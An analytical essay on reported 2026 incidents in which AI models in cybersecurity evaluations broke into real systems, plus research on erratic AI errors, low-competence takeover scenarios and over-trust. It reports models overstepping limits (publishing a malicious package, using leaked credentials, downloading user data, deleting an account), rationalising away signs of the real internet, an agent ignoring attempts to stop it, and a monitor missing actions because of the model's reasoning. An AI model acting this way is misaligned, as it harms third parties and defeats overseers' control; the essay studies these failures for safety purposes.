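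The incident that most concerns Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed software whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in Python. It decided to publish a harmful program under that name, which required an email address. It looked for a phone number to register one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the program. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. One company's system leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

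The other models went wrong in different ways:

- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine, decided that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional one's. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
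- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to quit, using a command that didn't work, and broke into someone else's machine.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

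Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1 percent of its actions. It once wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would not be okay, but then talked itself out of the idea. The research model was biased too, though less so. It judged 31 percent of the evidence to be real while it was considering the question, compared with 66 percent for separate copies.

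Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned for two reasons. The models' reasoning was biased, since they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company found no aims beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between copies, and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

Two results make the finding about concealment slightly less reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers told it its operators would not read the answer, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of doubts it had not expressed. Anthropic regards these signs as inconclusive and has asked METR to investigate independently.

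### Whether better judgement would have prevented the harm

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. To test whether a more sensible model would have stopped on its own, the researchers went back to points in the records of three incidents, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there.

Opus 4.7 would probably have done no harm if it had thought about whether it had permission. It went on to use the real company's system in about 69 percent of unedited reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining use was only reading. A firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. When the researchers asked the model who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

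Better judgement would also have helped the research model. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns from the point where it had originally stopped, so its restraint may have been luck. When the researchers inserted the thought that the company was real, it backed off every time. It also reliably gave up after losing its target if the instructions said it could do so without a penalty. The early version of Opus 4.6 might have been harmless if it had only had a working command for quitting.

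Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When it was given extra evidence that the internet was real just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Yet it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the evidence. When told outright that the computer was on the public internet, it never uploaded the program by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to use stopped it 90 percent of the time right after it read the reminder, but only 40 percent of the time three turns later.

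Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but often carried on with the task anyway. This makes the golem an imperfect comparison, because a golem doesn't understand that it is doing harm. Making such a model more perceptive would do little good unless it also gave more weight to the harm it might cause. If an AI wanted to do harm, better judgement would make it more dangerous.

Training can apparently reduce the problem. Anthropic had built training exercises with impossible tasks, in which a model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of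 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

Commercial pressure usually helps remove weaknesses, but it seems to have preserved this one. Customers like a model that keeps trying, and most will never see the rare case where it should have given up.

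### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The research model stopped in one run and carried on in most of the reruns. Such erratic behaviour raises the question of whether advanced AIs will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

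error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The paper adapts this calculation to multiple-choice questions and programming.

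The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes in AI. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts succeeded about as often, but their errors were much more inconsistent. Task difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is confused. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone doesn't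 cause it.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

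Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that size made errors more consistent, or made no difference, in most of the experiments. The critique also points out that error-incoherence is only a share, so a model with hardly any errors can still score very high. An invented example shows why this matters:

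| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The larger model makes far fewer errors of both kinds, yet its error-incoherence is twice as high. It would be better at carrying out almost any plan, including a harmful one. RobertM adds that a small model's bias may come from a lack of ability rather than wrong aims, and that the paper more or less assumes that AIs don't deliberately deceive people. The paper originally called its measure just "incoherence". One of the researchers agreed, in a reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

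The criticism seriously weakens the paper as evidence against a planned takeover. It does much less damage to the finding about longer reasoning, which RobertM doesn't dispute, although the models are now old. That finding makes accidents harder to prevent, because a few successful tests reveal little about an inconsistent system. Suppose an AI does something disastrous in one run out of 500. The chance that 100 test runs all go well is

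0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The developer would probably notice nothing, and a million runs by customers would then produce about 2,000 disasters.

Inconsistency should also make a long secret plan harder to carry out, since one strange action could expose it. An AI could reduce the problem by having several copies consider each decision. When the researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to group size. They point out that this is impractical for real-world actions, which an AI usually can't undo and retry. But an AI could still average several opinions before it acts.

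*Cognitive Dark Matter* gives a different measure of how models handle long tasks. It divides the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time by the length it completes half the time. If the model were equally likely to fail at every moment, the ratio would be about 0.32. It has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, but is only 0.04 for people, who are better at recovering from mistakes. If success falls along a Weibull curve, a standard way to model failures over time, these ratios imply that people would succeed about 21 percent of the time, and the models about 3 percent, on a task ten times as long as one they complete half the time.

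But the length of the tasks that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, while the ratio hardly changed. Models can take on longer plans by making fewer mistakes, even if they remain bad at recovering from them. So inconsistency seems more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent one.

The break-ins also don't look much like random accidents. When Anthropic reran the research model's long deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. That is closer to a consistent error, and it leaned towards whatever let the model finish its task.

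### Disasters that need little competence

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Kendiukhov (2026) argues that stories about AI takeover usually assume fairly competent defenders, whom only an extremely capable AI could defeat. He thinks people should also consider a moderately intelligent AI facing a civilisation that handles new threats badly.

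In one of his scenarios, AIs slightly above human level work with human sympathisers on a "supervirus". The work is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. Some people object but have no power, and those who do are busy, wrongly reassured or taking part. He also imagines a government ordering a company to switch off its safety measures because they hurt competitiveness, and companies refusing to use a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. An AI might not need to manipulate anyone into helping if enough people found the project exciting or profitable.

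Kendiukhov supports this with a list of real blunders. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward during training. Since people had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep until training finished. At Meta, the director of alignment at the company's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email. The agent began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.

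These stories show that experts can be careless, but people noticed both problems and stopped them. They are weak evidence that a society would ignore the open development of a deadly virus. Human competence was more mixed in the Anthropic incidents. PyPI removed Mythos 5's program in less than an hour. But the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

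One reader of *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that a disaster is much less likely to kill everyone if it doesn't involve superintelligence. It might instead destroy chip factories or research laboratories, which would stop AI from improving. Another reader hopes that a near miss will make organisations more careful, though the Hugging Face break-in prompted only a limited response.

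Kendiukhov's argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophes that leave survivors than for extinction. Even so, it makes an AI's weaknesses somewhat less reassuring, because an AI that is a poor strategist may still succeed if its opponents are poor strategists too.

### When people misjudge an uneven AI

People are more likely to respond badly to an AI if they misunderstand what it can do. They may assume it is harmless because they have seen it make mistakes, or reliable because they have seen it succeed.

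In a small example from *Cognitive Dark Matter*, researchers asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess problems that take one move to solve. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but most often set up positions that break the rules of chess. A novice programmer might struggle with the board, but would at least check that the problems worked. Someone who looked at only one part of the page might conclude from the positions that the models couldn't program, or trust the positions because the board worked.

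The paper calls such failures "alien" because they don't follow the patterns people are used to seeing in each other. It argues that this makes human intuitions about what an AI will do on a new task "dramatically off the mark". The failures may surprise developers too, because the test results published with three leading models largely left out abilities such as metacognition and social reasoning.

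Average test scores can also make an AI look more reliable than it is in use. Gans explains this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* with a bridge made of alternating spans, 2 metres and 8 metres long. The short spans are safe and the long ones are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is

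0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The spans represent gaps between the things an AI knows. Halving every gap makes the user safer, but the user still spends 80 percent of the time in the larger ones. In the full model, where the AI's knowledge is scattered at random, a user typically lands in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

This assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly over everything they might ask. Developers train AI most heavily on popular tasks, so many users probably meet fewer gaps than the model predicts. The result should hold better for unusual situations, where mistakes are also hardest to anticipate. Gans also shows that an AI too unreliable to use blindly can still be valuable to someone who knows where the gaps are, but finding them is hard. He cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on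 others that looked similar.

Over-trust has already caused security failures. Kendiukhov describes an AI agent at Meta that posted an answer without approval. An employee followed its inaccurate advice, which temporarily let staff see sensitive data they had no permission to view. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI excel in one area may overestimate how well it performs at its worst, and defer to it when they shouldn't.

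AI monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only what had happened, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

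Over-trust could make a better AI more dangerous. Suppose an AI gets one task in ten wrong, and people check its work carefully enough to catch 99 percent of the errors. Only 0.1 percent of tasks then end in an uncaught error. If a new version gets one task in 200 wrong and people stop checking, that figure rises to 0.5 percent. Five times as many errors get through, even though the AI makes one-twentieth as many. These numbers are invented, but people do have less reason to check a system that rarely fails.

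The opposite mistake is to treat an AI as harmless because it fails at something easy. Kendiukhov calls one version "false security", the belief that people are safe from extinction until a powerful AGI exists. Someone who saw chatbots recommend walking to the repair shop might have found warnings about AI hacking absurd, yet later models broke through the UK institute's hardest simulated network. None of these works measures how often such reassurance leads people to neglect precautions, so it is hard to tell whether false security does more harm than over-trust.

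Morris and colleagues suggest showing users a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and having models warn people or recommend another system when a task needs a skill they lack. A profile would help with weaknesses that somebody has measured. A model can give a useful warning only if it can identify its own weaknesses, and most models that researchers have tested were overconfident.
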